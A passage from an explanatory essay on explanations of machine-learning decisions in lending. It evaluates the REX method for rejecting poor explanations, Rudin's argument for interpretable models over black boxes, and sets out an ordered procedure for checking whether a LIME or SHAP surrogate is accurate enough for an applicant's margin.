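Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set τ. A lender could match the share of rejected cases to its staff's capacity or to the share of poor explanations in the training data. Neither method uses the size of the error or the applicant's margin.

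The first test of REX used five datasets, a linear model as the black box, and KernelSHAP explanations based on 100 samples. Software labeled an explanation good only if it was outside the least faithful tenth and the least stable tenth and was plausible, meaning that its contributions mostly agreed with medical guidelines or with lists of features that a fair model shouldn't use. REX's AUC for separating good explanations from bad ones ranged from 0.67 on synthetic breast-cancer records to 0.99 on COMPAS.

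REX beat all four alternatives on every dataset. Two of these rejected unusual cases or uncertain predictions, the third rejected unusual explanations, and the last adapted an existing method for predicting human preferences. But the comparison favoured REX, because the labels depended on faithfulness and stability, and only REX received those measurements as inputs. The first two alternatives didn't use the explanation at all.

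On data about sleep, the model's most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations. Rejecting uncertain predictions had an AUC of 0.24, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, while rejecting the most confident ones would have scored 0.76, almost the same as REX's 0.77. Stradiotti and colleagues conclude that confidence is only weakly related to the quality of an explanation, but on this data the relationship was strong and inverse. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a confident prediction comes with a good explanation.

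The second test used ratings from people. The black box, trained on 21,337 football shots from four countries, estimated the chance that a shot would produce a goal. KernelSHAP explained its predictions for 1,050 shots in Italy. Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people who knew the sport, and each explanation was rated from 1 to 5 by five of them. Explanations with an average rating below 3 counted as bad. The analysis excluded 26 participants who failed an attention check or gave uninformative ratings, as well as the explanations on which raters disagreed most.

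REX's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. The improvement is real but far too small for a lender to depend on, and it might be smaller if the disputed explanations were included.

A more basic limitation of the ratings is that the participants could see where the players stood but not how the model worked, so they could only judge whether an explanation matched their own understanding of football. If the model relied on something foolish and the explanation faithfully revealed it, they would probably rate the explanation as bad. Withholding that prediction might protect a user, but the developer needs to see the rejected explanation because it is evidence of a fault in the model.

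The opposite mistake is just as likely. The surrogate that halves the effect of our first applicant's debt could satisfy the raters and pass a faithfulness test based on rankings. REX can accept other measurements, so a lender could add the RMSE on fresh perturbations. Stradiotti and colleagues didn't test this addition, or whether people make better decisions with REX.

### Using an interpretable model instead

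Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no surrogate to introduce approximation error.

Rudin argues that this proposal often requires little loss of accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and debt, and have been prepared carefully, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm she developed with colleagues, produced a rule with three conditions based on age, sex and earlier offences that was about as accurate. She also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If many different models predict the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

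Simple models also make input errors easier to catch. The person affected can check three inputs, but a clerk's typing error in one of more than 130 can change their score without anybody noticing.

Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems easy to justify for lending, since a bank can't claim to need a black box if it never tried an interpretable model.

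The argument is strong in the first loan example. The bank could print its model's whole rule in one sentence, and the applicant would immediately see that fixing either problem is enough. It is weaker for photographs or sound, where individual raw inputs mean little, although Rudin has also worked on interpretable models for images. She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build. Her proposal also can't help an applicant whose bank already uses a black box.

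The usual reply is that approximate explanations can still help find faults. For example, a developer could see that something was wrong with the wolf classifier without knowing exactly how much weight it gave to snow.

This reply works because a developer can check a suspicion directly. Suppose a bank runs LIME on 10,000 past refusals, and 200 of the explanations give weight to the applicant's postcode. Staff can change the postcode in those 200 files and rerun the model. If half of those 200 explanations were wrong, the bank has wasted 100 queries and found 100 people whose scores depend on where they live. An applicant who acts on a wrong explanation, however, may spend years paying off a debt that wasn't the reason for the refusal.

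But LIME can also miss a fault. Even if the surrogates give postcode no weight, the model may still use it in a part of the data where they fit badly. Google warns in its documentation that feature contributions alone can't show whether a model is fair or of sound quality. A suspicious explanation is a reason to investigate the model, but finding nothing suspicious is very little evidence that the model is sound.

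Rudin's argument and the reply are largely compatible. A bank can use surrogate explanations to look for faults in its model without sending those explanations to applicants as the reasons for its decisions.

### An order for checking an explanation

The lender could have found out in advance that the surrogate was inadequate for the man with the car loan. The steps below order the checks to avoid wasted work. They are based on the mathematics and the experiments with software, but no study has tested the whole sequence with people who have a decision to make.

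1. **Write down the question.** If it concerns one specific change, the lender should make that change to the file, run the model once, and give the applicant the answer. A surrogate can only add error. If the question is more open, such as "what is the least I could change to get the loan?", a surrogate may help to narrow the search. Poyiadzi and colleagues argued for starting from the question, but nobody has tested whether doing so improves decisions.

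2. **Choose a neighbourhood that contains the possible answers.** The man with the car loan can take on debt or miss a payment, but he can't change his age, so the perturbations should leave his age alone. They should also extend far enough to include the changes he is considering. Experiments with software have shown repeatedly that the choice of neighbourhood changes both the weights and the measured fit. They haven't shown that applicants make better choices when the neighbourhood matches their question.

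3. **Compare the error on fresh files with the margin.** The relevant margin is the distance from the cut-off to the surrogate's output after the change. For the car loan this is 0.01, so even with normally distributed errors, the RMSE would have to be about 0.006 or less to give 95% confidence in a refusal. The lender can avoid assumptions about the distribution by counting. It draws fresh files for which the surrogate predicts a refusal and runs the model on them. As with a rule from Anchors, 59 refusals in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the model refuses at least 95% of such files. Researchers often score surrogates on fresh points, and the arithmetic of the margin is sound, but nobody has tried this as a rule for deciding what applicants see.

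4. **Check that the signs and the order of the features are stable.** Suppose the two largest weights in his explanation are −0.030 and −0.025, and each feature is present in half the perturbations. With an RMSE of 0.05 and 100 perturbations, the two would swap places in about 36% of runs. With 5,000, they would do so in less than 1%. Researchers have tested repeated runs and intervals thoroughly, and both are good at detecting sampling error. This step comes after the comparison with the margin because a badly fitting surrogate can pass it easily.

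5. **If any check fails, refit the surrogate, query the model directly, or withhold the explanation.** The right choice depends on which check failed and on who is asking.

Refitting makes sense when the cause of the problem is obvious. If the order of the features is unstable, more perturbations will help. If the error is too large, the lender can narrow the neighbourhood, add a term for the interaction between two features, or try a small tree. These changes often reduced the error in published experiments. The lender then has to return to the third step with new files, because repeatedly choosing the surrogate that scores best on the same files would make the fit look better than it is.

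Testing the model directly often takes fewer queries than people expect. If the lender picks one typical value from each of LIME's four ranges per column, a ten-column file has 3,675 versions that differ from it in one, two or three columns. Running them all takes fewer queries than LIME's default of 5,000 and gives the model's exact output for each version. Finding how far an amount must change takes extra queries, but if more debt never raises the score, eight are enough to find, to within $100, how much an applicant who owes $21,000 must reduce her debt to get the loan.

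Changing one column at a time can miss every reason for a refusal. If the model refuses anyone who has either of two problems, an applicant with both will still be refused after fixing one, so the lender has to try pairs as well. With hundreds of columns there are too many combinations to run, but a surrogate can suggest which to try first. The answers apply only to the current model, so a lender that retrains it every month should date them. A change the search finds may also be impossible in practice, for example if the applicant can only clear a debt by spending savings that also count towards his score.

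An applicant who can't query the model should ask the lender to do it. If the lender refuses, and the explanation comes with neither a stated neighbourhood nor an error measured on fresh files, she can't tell whether her margin is larger than the error. She can reasonably use the explanation as a list of things to ask about, but she shouldn't pay off a loan or turn down a job because of it.

Withholding an explanation is the last resort, and the experiments with people don't yet show that it helps. An American lender that refuses an applicant must still give her the principal reasons, so it would have to find them by querying the model, hand the case to a person who can give their own reasons, or make the decision with a model it can explain.
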